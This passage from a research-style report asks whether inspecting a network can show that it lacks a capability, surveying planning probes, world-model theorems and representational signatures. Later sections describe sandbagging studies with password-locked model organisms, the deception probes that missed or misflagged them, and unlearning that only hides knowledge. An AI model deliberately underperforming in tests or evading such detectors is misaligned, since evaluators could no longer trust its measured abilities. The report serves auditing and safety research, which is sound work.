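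Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that predicting a model's future words from its activations is not enough to show planning. For example, a probe could predict the later outputs of a model writing 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but the task requires no planning. They count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a future word that both causes it to produce that word later and makes it choose earlier words that lead up to it.

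One of their tests uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right next word is "an" only because "accountant" comes after it. They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, and the two smallest always wrote "a". The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters often failed, but they had features for the planned word. Multiplying those features by five made these models much more likely to write "an" in sentences where they had failed. As with the forgotten chess puzzles, the failures did not mean that the mechanism was missing, although here it was weak.

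Evidence of planning in rhymes is weaker for models other than Claude. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models often identify a rhyme ahead of time, but that it rarely affects the rest of the line, even in the large models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that probes for the rhyme do clearly better at the line break than at later words, but only in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models tested. According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, completes the same kind of rhyme by improvising. On simple programming problems, it switches between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next.

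*What's the plan?* (2026) proposes a simpler test that doesn't need features. The researcher has a model write the second line of a couplet, removes the first line and the last word of the second, and asks the model to finish the second line. If it still picks a word with the original rhyme, the earlier words in the line must have been leading towards it.

### A careful negative result

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters for the kind of rhyme planning found in Claude and did not find it. Adding a feature for a rhyme word at the line break had a strong but brief effect. In one model, the injected word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 attempts, but the injection had no useful influence on the rhyme about six words later.

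With steering, 38 of this model's 720 lines ended in the injected rhyme, compared with 21 without it. This result did not meet the criteria that Jacopin had set in advance. The measure was also biased towards finding a plan, because a line could count as a success by repeating the injected word. When Jacopin excluded lines in which that word appeared before the end, the counts were 4 with steering and 20 without.

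Since the features might have been the wrong ones, Jacopin also ran an experiment that didn't rely on features. It used pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme for the fourth. Jacopin copied the activations at the line break, in every layer, from one poem into the other. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the copying, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment was large enough to detect a switch in 1.4% of lines. The activations at the two line breaks differed, so they contained some information about the word that set the rhyme, but changing them had no detectable effect on the rhyme.

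This result is much more informative than a failed probe because the experiment had controls and a stated limit on the size of effect it could have missed. Jacopin still reports the plan as "not recovered" rather than "refuted". The patching experiment covers one model, seven pairings of poems and one position in the text. It also leaves the last word of the third line in place, so the model could have used that word to form a plan after starting the fourth line. The experiment provides no evidence about larger models, where the other studies find more planning.

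These models never rhymed when given bare prompts, but suitable opening lines raised the rate to 78%. Someone who had tried only bare prompts would have had no rhymes to study.

### What a null result would have meant

Nobody built a planner into any of these networks. The Sokoban network learned from rewards, and Claude learned mainly by predicting text. Leela's developers trained its network to imitate the results of a search program, which makes look-ahead less surprising there, but they did not program a look-ahead method into it. A developer's assurance that a system has no planning component is therefore weak evidence that it cannot plan.

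The researchers also had a good idea of what to look for. In chess, they knew the best line of play and guessed that the network would store a future move on the squares involved. The square where a piece lands mattered a great deal, but Cruz found negligible effects for the square where it starts. Jenner and colleagues don't know for certain why. If they had tested only the starting squares, they would probably have found nothing, and the natural conclusion would have been that Leela does not look ahead.

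In Sokoban, a null result could have come from a poor probe. Editing along a probe's direction for player movement changed the player's move in 20.7% of cases, while editing the corresponding channels directly changed it in 53.2%. The probes had given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan, which made the plan look less important than it was. With Claude, the search depended on having a feature for each planned word, and it found nothing for about half the poems.

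Rhymes may be unusually easy to find. In an earlier study, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), Jacopin searched for similar features that would reveal planning in code and in cooking instructions, and found no usable ones. Jacopin argues that poems are common enough in the training data for models to develop separate features for groups of rhyming words, but that code and cooking don't produce such neat groups. Jacopin concludes that the method cannot be applied in those areas, but explicitly does not conclude that the models cannot plan there. This matters for claims about planning in general, because most planning has nothing as distinctive as a rhyme to search for.

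### From Sokoban to planning in general

Each of these findings shows that a network plans its chess moves, its box pushes or its rhymes. Even when researchers understand the mechanism well, the finding does not establish whether that network can plan in other kinds of task.

The Sokoban network's kernels extend a path from one square to the next in four directions. They contain some of the game's rules, such as where a box ends up after a push. Taufeeque and colleagues report no evidence that the network could replace these rules with those of a different problem, such as scheduling deliveries or proving a theorem. A general planner would need to take in new rules and goals and search with them.

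However, playing only one game does not prove that the network's planning is narrow. Computer scientists have shown that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means that anyone can efficiently translate a very wide class of problems, including many planning problems, into Sokoban levels. A program that solved every level could therefore solve all of those problems once they were translated. The trained network is far from doing this. Its known abilities cover small boards, plus one large board after a change to its weights, and translated problems would often need far larger levels that look nothing like those it trained on. The limits of its planning depend on how well its method copes with such levels.

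The drone network raises the same difficulty, since its maps can also encode scheduling problems. If the inspector found channels that store routes and kernels that extend them around obstacles, the next test would be whether those kernels still work on maps that encode scheduling problems. Even if they failed, the network might have a second planning mechanism, perhaps in channels like the 21 that Taufeeque and colleagues could not label. Researchers could say in advance roughly what a plan would look like for chess, Sokoban and rhymes, but they cannot do this for general planning unless all general planners turn out to share some structure.

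## Must general ability leave a recognisable structure inside a network?

If all general planners did share a structure, the inspector could look for that structure instead of looking for planning. The argument would run as follows:

1. Every network with ability C contains structure S.
2. This network does not contain S.
3. Therefore this network lacks C.

The argument is valid, so its conclusion is true if both premises are. Both hold in the small case of the network that averages four pixels. Any network that can name the lit diagonal must produce different activations for the two diagonals, and this one demonstrably produces the same activations for both.

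Premise 1 covers every possible network with the ability, including designs that nobody has built. Premise 2 is a claim of absence, so the argument helps only if S is easier to rule out than C. A loose definition of S makes premise 1 easy to prove, but narrow networks then usually contain S too, so the inspector cannot clear them.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) criticise the good regulator theorem of 1970 for using "model" so loosely that a rule that takes the same action in every state can count as one. People often cite the theorem as proof that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it.

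### A theorem about planners

Their own theorem is a much more substantial version of premise 1. The structure is a world model, meaning an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They prove that if an agent can reach a wide range of multi-step goals, anyone who can query its choices can use those choices to calculate this estimate.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and does not choose at random. A goal is a list of sub-goals to achieve in order, such as "eventually reach the depot, then land at the next step", or a choice between several such lists. A goal's depth is the length of its longest list. The agent must be competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth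 n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For example, if δ = 0.1 and the best possible agent has an 80% chance of success, this agent needs at least a 72% chance.

The estimate P̂ then satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The proof uses goals that work like bets. Suppose that, because of wind, each attempt to fly through a gap between two buildings succeeds with probability 0.3. The inspector gives the drone network a goal it can meet either by first turning left and then getting through the gap at most r times in ten attempts, or by first turning right and then getting through more than r times. The network cannot change the odds of an attempt, so only its choice of first turn affects its chance of meeting the goal.

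The probability of at most two successes is 38%, and the probability of at most three is 65%. A perfect agent therefore turns right when r is 2 and left when r is 3. The inspector raises r one step at a time, sees where the choice switches, and concludes that the median number of successes is three in ten. The inspector needs only the network's first move for each goal, so no drone has to fly.

An agent with a badly wrong estimate cannot be competent at these goals. If it acted as though the gap worked 60% of the time, it would still turn right when r is 5, and would have a 5% chance of success when it could have had 95%. A slightly imperfect agent may switch early or late, so the bound loosens as δ grows. Each attempt takes two sub-goals and the opening move takes one, so a goal of depth 201 contains 100 attempts. With δ = 0.1 and a true probability of one half, the estimate at that depth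 is within 5.3 percentage points of the true value. Getting within one point takes a depth of about 5,600.

Multi-step goals are essential here. Richens and colleagues also construct an agent that is optimal for every goal it must reach at its next step, whatever the transition probabilities, so those probabilities cannot be inferred from its choices.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. Agents that randomise their choices must also contain a world model, provided δ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between the two options would always have at least half the best possible chance of reaching the goal. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough for agents that don't randomise, and that the error then shrinks roughly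 in proportion to (log n)/n.

The extension to agents that cannot see the full state is odder, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the true states, so after its first action the agent can act at random and achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without any information about the underlying world. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if later successes counted for less.

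### What the inspector could conclude from it

The theorem also implies that if the estimate recovered from a network's choices is wrong by more than the bound, the network is not competent at that depth. Suppose the gap works half the time, but the drone network's choices on goals of depth 201 give an estimate of 70%. The error is 20 percentage points and the bound is 5.3, so the network must have less than 90% of the best possible chance on at least one goal of depth 201 or less.

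This proves that a planning ability is absent, but the ability is very demanding. A network that lacks it may fail on one goal and do well on nearly all the others. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The world models recovered from the agents' choices still had a low average error. This error was lower for agents that could handle deeper goals, and it fell with depth at about the rate given by the bound.

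The certificate also adds little to ordinary testing. The inspector has to know the true probability, and infers the network's wrong estimate from cases where the network picks the less likely option. Those cases are already failures at the task. A network that misread the inspector's encoding of the goals, or one trained to choose badly in tests, would produce the same estimate, so the proof establishes only absence by default.

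If the drone network is competent at a wide range of multi-step routes, the theorem implies that its choices encode a model of its airspace, so a search for a world model will probably find one. But the theorem applies to one fixed environment at a time, so finding a world model doesn't distinguish a narrow planner from one that can also handle new rules.

Richens and colleagues recover the world model from the agent's choices without examining its activations. The choices depend on the activations, so the information must be somewhere in them, but the theorem doesn't restrict its form. A huge table listing the right first action for every goal would satisfy the theorem, even though none of its entries is a transition probability. To show from a network's internals that it lacks a world model, an inspector would have to rule out every possible encoding, which probes could not do. Richens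 and colleagues note that probes may even find world knowledge that their own method misses, for example in an agent that has learned how its environment works but plans badly.

### A provable requirement that nearly every transformer meets

One version of premise 1 is easy to prove for language and code, for the same reason as with the two diagonals. A network that always closes brackets correctly must be in a different internal state after "((" than after "(".

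This requirement excludes almost nothing. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that even transformers with random weights almost certainly give different texts different internal representations. A useful structure has to be more specific, and researchers have found several candidates in language models.

### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "Mrs Dalloway" appears in a text and "Mrs" appears again later, the head looks up what followed the first "Mrs" and makes "Dalloway" more likely. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) proposed that such heads account for much of in-context learning, which it measured by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

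Olsson and colleagues compared transformers that had induction heads with transformers that did not. In transformers with two or more layers, the heads form during a short period early in training, when in-context learning also improves sharply. Standard one-layer transformers show no such improvement, and they cannot form induction heads, which normally rely on another head in an earlier layer. When the researchers altered the design so that one layer was enough, one-layer transformers showed the improvement too. Ablating the heads in small models made in-context learning worse. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational.

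These are good reasons to think that induction heads matter in transformers trained on text, but the heads are not necessary in general. Mamba, a recurrent language model that Gu and Dao introduced in 2023, has no attention heads, yet it solved an artificial version of the same lookup task on sequences of a million tokens.

If we assume Mamba must have an equivalent mechanism, we could redefine S as anything that looks up what came next last time, but this would do little more than describe the ability. It would make premise 1 true by definition and turn premise 2 into the inspector's original question. Even if the argument worked, it would cover only one part of language ability, since a network could continue repeated patterns without any grasp of grammar or meaning.

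### Features shared across languages

Some models use the same internal features for several languages. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of "small". They found the English words "big" and "bigger" in its middle layers, and when they swapped these for "long" and "longer", the Chinese answer changed from "big" to "long". This fits earlier findings that multilingual models do some of their processing in a shared form close to English.

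Features shared across languages cannot be necessary for fluency, since a model trained only on English can be fluent without them. They might be necessary for using knowledge learned in one language to answer questions in another. To test that, researchers would need to find multilingual networks that lack this transfer and check whether they also lack the shared features.

### A workspace of unspoken words

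That paper's main finding is a more promising candidate because it concerns flexible reasoning in general. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic borrowed the idea of a global workspace from neuroscience. According to that theory, the brain does most of its processing in specialised systems, and a small amount of information enters a shared workspace where many systems can use it.

The Jacobian lens is a method for finding concepts that a model is ready to put into words. For each layer, it calculates how a small change in the activations would affect the model's present and later outputs, averaged over 1,000 prompts. This gives one direction in the activations for each token in the model's vocabulary. Activity along the "spider" direction means that the model is disposed to say "spider", though it may never do so. In the middle layers, about 25 of these directions are typically active at once,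 and they never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The direction for "spider" is active while the model computes the answer, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. When the researchers swapped this direction for the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, similar swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

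They also ablated the ten most active directions at every position, across a band of layers. At the strongest setting, Sonnet 4.5 answered almost none of the multi-step questions correctly. Its translations, summaries and sonnets also got much worse. But the model still wrote fluently, judged whether sentences were grammatical, and picked answers out of a passage about as well as before. It also did much better on mathematics problems when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once.

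So the workspace isn't necessary for fluent language, even in a model that has one. At most, it could be necessary for reasoning that a model does without writing it down. Ablating the workspace in one model also cannot establish that every capable network needs one.

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues), a set of responses that Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda argues that a model that reasons in several steps should have somewhere to keep intermediate results. To calculate (3 + 4) × 2 without writing anything down, a model naturally works out 7 first. Later layers can use the 7 only if the activations that pass between layers contain it.

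This makes a working memory likely, but a network could also memorise the answer, or add 3 × 2 to 4 × 2 and never represent 7. The argument also doesn't require the network to store its results along directions that correspond to words. Nanda replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from another developer, but suspects some details will differ between models. He also thinks that models don't always use this memory and that the lens captures it imperfectly.

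The other commentators give a reason to expect the structure to vary. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory of the brain, predict that the human workspace relies on particular cells with long connections, and they note that recurrent activity sustains it. The language model uses the same units for everything and has almost no recurrent activity. If both have a workspace, the structure they share is a pattern of use, so an inspector cannot find it by looking for a particular part or layout.

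Premise 2 is also hard to check. The lens needs an output vocabulary, and the drone network's outputs are waypoints, so the lens could show only where the network was disposed to fly. A blank reading is ambiguous even in a language model. Swaps worked poorly for number words, and Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the model handles small numbers outside the workspace or stores them along directions the lens misses. They are also unsure why the lens finds almost nothing in the first third of the layers.

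All the experiments above start from capable models. The closest they come to a network without the ability is an ablated copy of Sonnet 4.5, which differs from a network that never learned to reason. A network that never learned to reason might have no workspace, or it might have one that holds nothing useful. In the second case, the inspector could not certify that the ability is absent by looking for a workspace.

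### Do capable networks end up alike?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue that networks become more alike as they improve, even when their architectures or kinds of training data differ. If this is right, premise 1 could be true even without a proof, because training would keep arriving at the same solution.

Huh and colleagues compared pairs of networks by giving both the same items, finding each item's nearest neighbours in each network's activations, and measuring how much the two sets of neighbours overlapped. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks resembled one another more. Better language models also resembled vision models more, but the highest overlap between language and vision was only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that counts as strong agreement. A trend like this also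 allows exceptions, which premise 1 rules out. Two networks could also group the same items together but do different things with them.

Networks can learn different ways to compute the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small networks to do modular addition, with numbers wrapping around at 59, and found two algorithms. Both place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a 12-hour clock.

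In the "clock" algorithm, the network adds the angles of the two numbers, so the angles for 3 and 5 add up to the angle for 8. This requires the network to multiply activations. In the "pizza" algorithm, the network averages the two numbers' positions on the clock face. The average of 3 o'clock and 5 o'clock lies towards 4 o'clock. The average of 9 and 11, which also add up to 8 on a clock, lies towards 10 o'clock, directly opposite. Both averages fall on the line from 4 to 10, so the network can treat that line as meaning 8. The method fails for 1 and 7 because they are opposite each other, so their average is the centre, which lies on the line for every answer. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

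Modest changes to the network's attention mechanism and width affected which algorithm it learned, and some networks ran several at once. An inspector who had studied only clock networks might conclude that addition requires the multiplication step, and so wrongly certify that a pizza network cannot add.

A defender of premise 1 could argue that the recognisable structure is the circle, which both algorithms use. McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that the various solutions to modular addition are all versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. But a lookup table of all 3,481 answers would also add perfectly without containing a circle.

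The best argument for premise 1 is that no table of manageable size could cover general coding or planning. A network of 20 million parameters with such an ability would therefore have to use some compact method, and there may be far fewer compact methods than ways to fill a table. This is plausible, but even a task much simpler than coding has at least two compact methods, the clock and the pizza. A proof that the drone network is too small for any compact method would be a different kind of argument, about the network's resources.

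### How to test a proposed signature

Showing that general ability requires a particular structure means testing many networks, with and without the ability, rather than studying one capable network in more depth. Each combination of ability and structure, present or absent, supports a different conclusion.

| | Structure found | Structure not found |
|---|---|---|
| **Network has the ability** | Consistent with premise 1 | Premise 1 is false, or the detector missed the structure |
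| **Network lacks the ability** | The argument cannot clear this network | The argument would clear this network correctly |

Researchers would define the structure and decide how to detect it before seeing any results. They would then train transformers, recurrent networks and other designs, at several sizes, on data that teaches the ability and on similar data that does not. One team would measure the ability and try hard to elicit it, since a network that can do the task but fails by default would otherwise be misclassified as lacking the ability. Another team would look for the structure without access to those scores.

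If 299 capable networks all contained the structure, the formula for planted cases would support the claim, at 95% confidence, that at least 99% of such networks contain it. The structure's usefulness to an inspector also depends on how often it appears in networks without the ability. If nine in ten of those networks also contain it, the inspector could clear only one in ten of them.

For the hardest part of the test, researchers could try to break the rule by rewarding networks for learning the ability and penalising them whenever the detector found the structure. A network that learned the ability without triggering the detector would show that the detector is unreliable or that the structure is unnecessary. Either result would rule out a certificate based on that detector.

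A small team could train thousands of networks this way for modular addition, or for planning in an environment with 20 states. General language and coding ability are much harder to test, because every network that has them is expensive to train. Most existing ones are transformers trained on similar text, so a few hundred of them would provide far fewer independent cases.

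## Can inspection tell a missing capability from a hidden or suppressed one?

Any such experiment needs networks that certainly lack the ability, and failing a task does not prove that a network lacks it. The network may be *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing below its real ability in a test. Or its developer may have tried *unlearning*, which is training meant to remove knowledge or an ability, and only suppressed the ability. If the drone network fails every coding test, the inspector still has to rule out sandbagging and suppression before concluding that it cannot code.

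### Five models and a blinded team

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published the results of a game it had run to test how well people can tell a hidden capability from a missing one. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team of three or four people supplied five language models. A blue team of the same size had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had trained them.

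Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked, meaning they underperformed unless the input contained a particular password. Researchers call planted cases like these *model organisms*. The red team could prove the hidden ability was there by supplying the password, which had to raise a sandbagging model's score by at least 10 percentage points on at least one test. Cedar underperformed on many tests, and Oak only on a set of hacking exercises. The other tests covered general reasoning, programming, expert-level science and noughts and crosses. The other three models, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were honest.

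The blue team had the weights, the scores and the transcripts, but not the passwords. It could change any input and compare each model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model it knew to be honest. To win, it had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to both sandbagging models and at most 50% to all three honest ones, and support its accusations with clear evidence.

The game also required that no honest model score more than five points below the model it was made from on any test. Taylor and colleagues explain that they would not have needed this rule if there were a reliable way to verify that a model had lost an ability. Without one, they had to assume that a model whose score had dropped might be underperforming only under certain conditions. Baobab and Maple lost about ten points on the hacking exercises after fine-tuning. Even the people who had trained them could not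 certify that the loss was real, so the red team left those exercises out for both models.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours, could not train the models, and classified one of the five correctly. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct demonstrations from a stronger model. It classified two correctly. Nobody told the team its results between the phases.

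| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated these figures, since it could win only by making confident accusations. The scores are weak evidence, because someone who tossed a coin for each model would get one or none right about 19% of the time. In the second phase, the team gave both Oak and Maple 49%, which was counted as wrong for Oak and right for Maple.

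The team's mistakes about Cedar and Yew are more informative, because it took a model that lacked an ability for one that was hiding it, and the reverse. Yew was a copy of the small model that the team already knew to be honest, with added layers that changed nothing. It did badly on hard tests because it lacked the ability. The team expected the unknown models to be stronger than this and found Yew's behaviour suspicious, for example when it repeated commands that had already failed. Cedar is a much larger model, but without its password its answers closely resembled those of the same small model. The team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts and concluded that it was the only one of the five models fit to deploy.

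Even the correct verdict on Oak was partly luck. Oak was sandbagging on hacking, not general reasoning, but the team was most suspicious of its general reasoning (92%, compared with 75% for hacking). The team did better in an earlier trial game with simpler models, catching one of two sandbagging models and accusing none of the three honest ones. However, those honest models had no unusual behaviors that could have misled the team.

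### What the tests of internals found

In the first phase, the blue team also used deception probes, which it trained to distinguish activations recorded after an instruction to be honest from those recorded after an instruction to be dishonest. Cedar's deception scores were high on many tests, at both a middle layer and the final one, and no other model's scores were so consistently high. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that Cedar's deception scores were also higher without the password than with it, and that this was not just because Cedar gave more wrong answers without it. The exception was noughts and crosses, where these scores tended to be higher when Cedar played correctly than when it blundered.

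The probes also raised false alarms. Baobab and Oak both overused double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions, and the probes reacted strongly to these habits. The team noticed this but had no clean way to correct for it. Maple's scores looked high compared with a small sample of ordinary conversations, but the difference disappeared when Taylor and colleagues later used a larger and more varied sample. Oak's probe scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had the password. The team did not know this during the game, but it discarded Oak's probes because their scores did not rise when the team told Oak to underperform. The team did not trust the other probes enough to use them, although they would have somewhat improved its predictions.

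A deception probe looks for signs that a model is misrepresenting something, not for the ability itself. A high score is a reason to distrust a poor test result. But a network may underperform without representing this as deception, so a low score does little to show that the result can be trusted. Taylor and colleagues suspect that their own models had learned something closer to a reflex. The drone network's developer might also have used unlearning to suppress the network's coding ability, and then there may be no deception to detect.

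Once they knew which models were sandbagging, Taylor and colleagues tried other methods, including probes trained on examples of sandbagging instead of general dishonesty. These probes gave Cedar high sandbagging scores on hacking and noughts and crosses, but not on general reasoning, where it was also sandbagging. The probes did not detect Oak's sandbagging.

Sparse autoencoders revealed suspicious features in Cedar and Oak, related to programming errors, hedging and refusals. One feature, which an automated system labelled as acknowledging that information might be incorrect, was more active in Cedar during tests than during ordinary chat. But its strength correlated only weakly with how much Cedar underperformed, and it was not among the most active features, so someone who did not already know the answer could easily have overlooked it. The honest model from which the red team made Cedar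 and Oak also looked suspicious, because its most active feature during the tests concerned refusing unethical requests, although the model refused nothing. Taylor and colleagues disagree about whether sparse autoencoders would have helped the blue team.

They also added random noise to the weights, which might disrupt whatever was holding performance down. For each task, they divided the best accuracy at any noise level by the accuracy without noise. This ratio averaged 1.094 when models were sandbagging and 1.038 when they were performing well. The difference was statistically significant but inconsistent across tasks. Taking the best of several noisy results also tends to push the ratio above 1 for any model.

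### What one correct demonstration can restore

Training was much better at bringing out hidden abilities. For each model and test, the blue team chose a task the model had struggled with and a transcript in which a stronger model solved it. The team fine-tuned the model on this one transcript many times and kept the version that scored best on the test. Cedar then did better than it had with its password. The team ran out of time to try this with Oak on the hacking exercises, but Taylor and colleagues later did. Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

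A single transcript can't teach a model much science or hacking, so a large gain suggests the ability was already there. But honest models gained too. Baobab improved by 10 points on the science questions, and the trusted small model by 10 on part of the reasoning test. In noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100%, because the opponent always plays the same way and a model can win by copying the demonstrated moves. Oak's gain was far larger than the 13 points its password unlocked. Since the team kept the version with the best test score, all these gains are probably somewhat inflated.

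Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and they advise developers to concentrate on removing it. False alarms about sandbagging matter less to an inspector who has to certify absence, because if one demonstration raises a score by 10 points, the original score was too low, whether or not that was deliberate.

However, the demonstration has to come from the right task. Training Cedar on a science question also raised its scores by 17 points on hacking and 41 on noughts and crosses, but training Oak on other tests did not improve its hacking score. An inspector who trains the drone network on a few kinds of programming problem could miss an ability confined to another kind. Training the models not to refuse harmful requests restored no hidden abilities here, although it had in some earlier studies.

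We can't estimate detection rates from this game. It involved only ten model organisms, including those in the trial, and one blue team. Both sandbagging models in the final game came from the same original model, and all the tests had clear right answers. Password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than models that sandbag strategically, which might perform well during training and underperform again afterwards. The rules also barred the red team from training its models to evade activation-based detectors, so a hostile developer could make the probes less reliable than they were in this game.

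*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) measures detection rates, but for a method that uses only a model's answers. The method flags a model when its passes and failures don't fit its overall score, as when it fails easy items but passes hard ones. At a threshold that also flags 10% of genuine models, it caught 28 of 31 runs in which a model underperformed on selected items, and 29 of 30 in which a trigger set off the underperformance. When a model underperformed uniformly on all items, the method caught 11 of 31 runs. Seven of those 11 came from one of the three set-ups. In the other two, it caught 4 of 21, about twice the false-alarm rate. The items came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, so the rates may be different for tests of ability. But an inspector should worry most about uniform underperformance, because it makes a model look like a weaker one.

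### How much returns after unlearning

Researchers usually judge unlearning by whether a model still answers questions about the removed topic, and some methods do very well on this test. Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested two of these methods in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* and found that rephrasing the questions or putting five examples in the prompt could raise accuracy more than tenfold. Training the models on unrelated data restored almost all of their original performance.

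Retraining a model to test whether it still holds some knowledge may teach it that knowledge afresh. Training on unrelated data avoids this, because the data doesn't contain the missing facts. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) instead fine-tuned models on some of the facts that unlearning should have removed, then tested them on other removed facts that nobody could guess from the first set. For example, if a model has unlearned the birthdays of 200 people and training on 100 of them brings back the other 100, the second hundred must still have been in the weights. For knowledge that models had acquired in pretraining (the first stage of training, on general text), this method recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning.

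This is strong evidence that the methods hid the facts instead of removing them. Such a test is harder to build for a broad ability, because its parts are not independent of one another the way birthdays are. Someone who learns to write one kind of program gets better at writing others. If the drone network improved at sorting lists after training on arithmetic programs, the inspector could not be sure whether the training had uncovered an old skill or taught a new one.

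### Models that never saw the material

The best reference for real absence is a model that never had the knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after filtering out documents on biology that might help someone make a weapon. They tested the models on harmless questions about related topics. When the models rated each possible answer separately, without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance. On multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with *circuit breaking*, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's activations on unwanted topics. The filtering did not noticeably harm other abilities.

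O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on relevant text. The models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens, over ten times as much as existing safeguards applied after training could withstand. That is still only about 0.06% of the tokens the models had originally trained on, and each attack took around 17 hours on two processors. The result therefore supports a claim of absence under further training, but only up to an amount of training that many people could exceed.

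Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles separated the two kinds of model more clearly. It quickly undid circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models' answers, because unrelated text can restore knowledge that a safeguard was suppressing but can't teach a model what it never learned.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found a similar contrast with medical knowledge. When researchers fine-tuned both kinds of model on medical text, the unlearned model's prediction errors fell steeply almost at once, while the filtered models' errors fell gradually. Filtering was up to ten times as robust as unlearning in models with 1.8 billion parameters, and the gap grew with model size.

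Even a model trained on filtered data may know something about the filtered topic. *DETER* (2026) points out that filters only estimate which documents teach a topic, so a model can still learn some of it from the remaining text. *DecisionUnlearn-Bench* (2026) notes that a model retrained without certain task data may still recognise some of the deleted material, because it can draw on earlier training or infer things from the data that was kept. Signs of knowledge therefore don't prove that the model was trained on the deleted data.

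O'Brien and colleagues, too, removed knowledge rather than skill. When they put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered biology questions well, so the models could still read and use such material. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxic language, which don't depend on precise knowledge. General planning would probably also be hard to filter out, since the Sokoban network learned to plan by playing a game, without any text about planning.

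### Traces that unlearning leaves behind

If filtered and unlearned models differ this much under retraining, their weights should differ in some way beforehand. Several studies have found traces of unlearning in activations, but these traces can mean different things.

*Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish unlearned models from the originals. Classifiers that used activations just before the output were almost always right, and did much better than those that used the models' written answers. This can help detect whether someone has altered a model, but it doesn't show that the knowledge is still there, since a method that removed the knowledge completely might leave an equally clear trace.

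*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) examined two reasoning models for traces of an unlearned behaviour. Before unlearning, probes on the activations were 99% accurate at identifying which of two contrasting conditions a prompt presented. Afterwards, they were still 93 to 99% accurate. The direction that separated the conditions had hardly changed at an early layer, but at a late layer the activations had moved from one side of it to the other. The paper reasonably describes the removal as shallow, but the probes' accuracy alone would be weak evidence of that. The two conditions come from different prompts, and a language model's activations differ between texts, so probes might separate the conditions just as well in a model that never had the behaviour. The paper also tried to predict from the activations which prompts would trigger the behaviour,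 but the predictions were too inaccurate, even in the original models, to settle whether a precursor had survived.

A more specific approach is to look for signs that a model has learned about a named entity. Earlier research found "known" features, which are active for entities a model has learned about, and "unknown" features, which are active for entities it hasn't. According to *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), a common family of unlearning methods partly suppresses the "known" features but does not activate the "unknown" ones. The paper's own method changes both. That may be better unlearning, but it also shows that training can make a model's activations resemble those for an entity it hasn't learned about. Once a developer has trained a model to score well on such a measure, a good score is much weaker evidence that the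 knowledge is gone.

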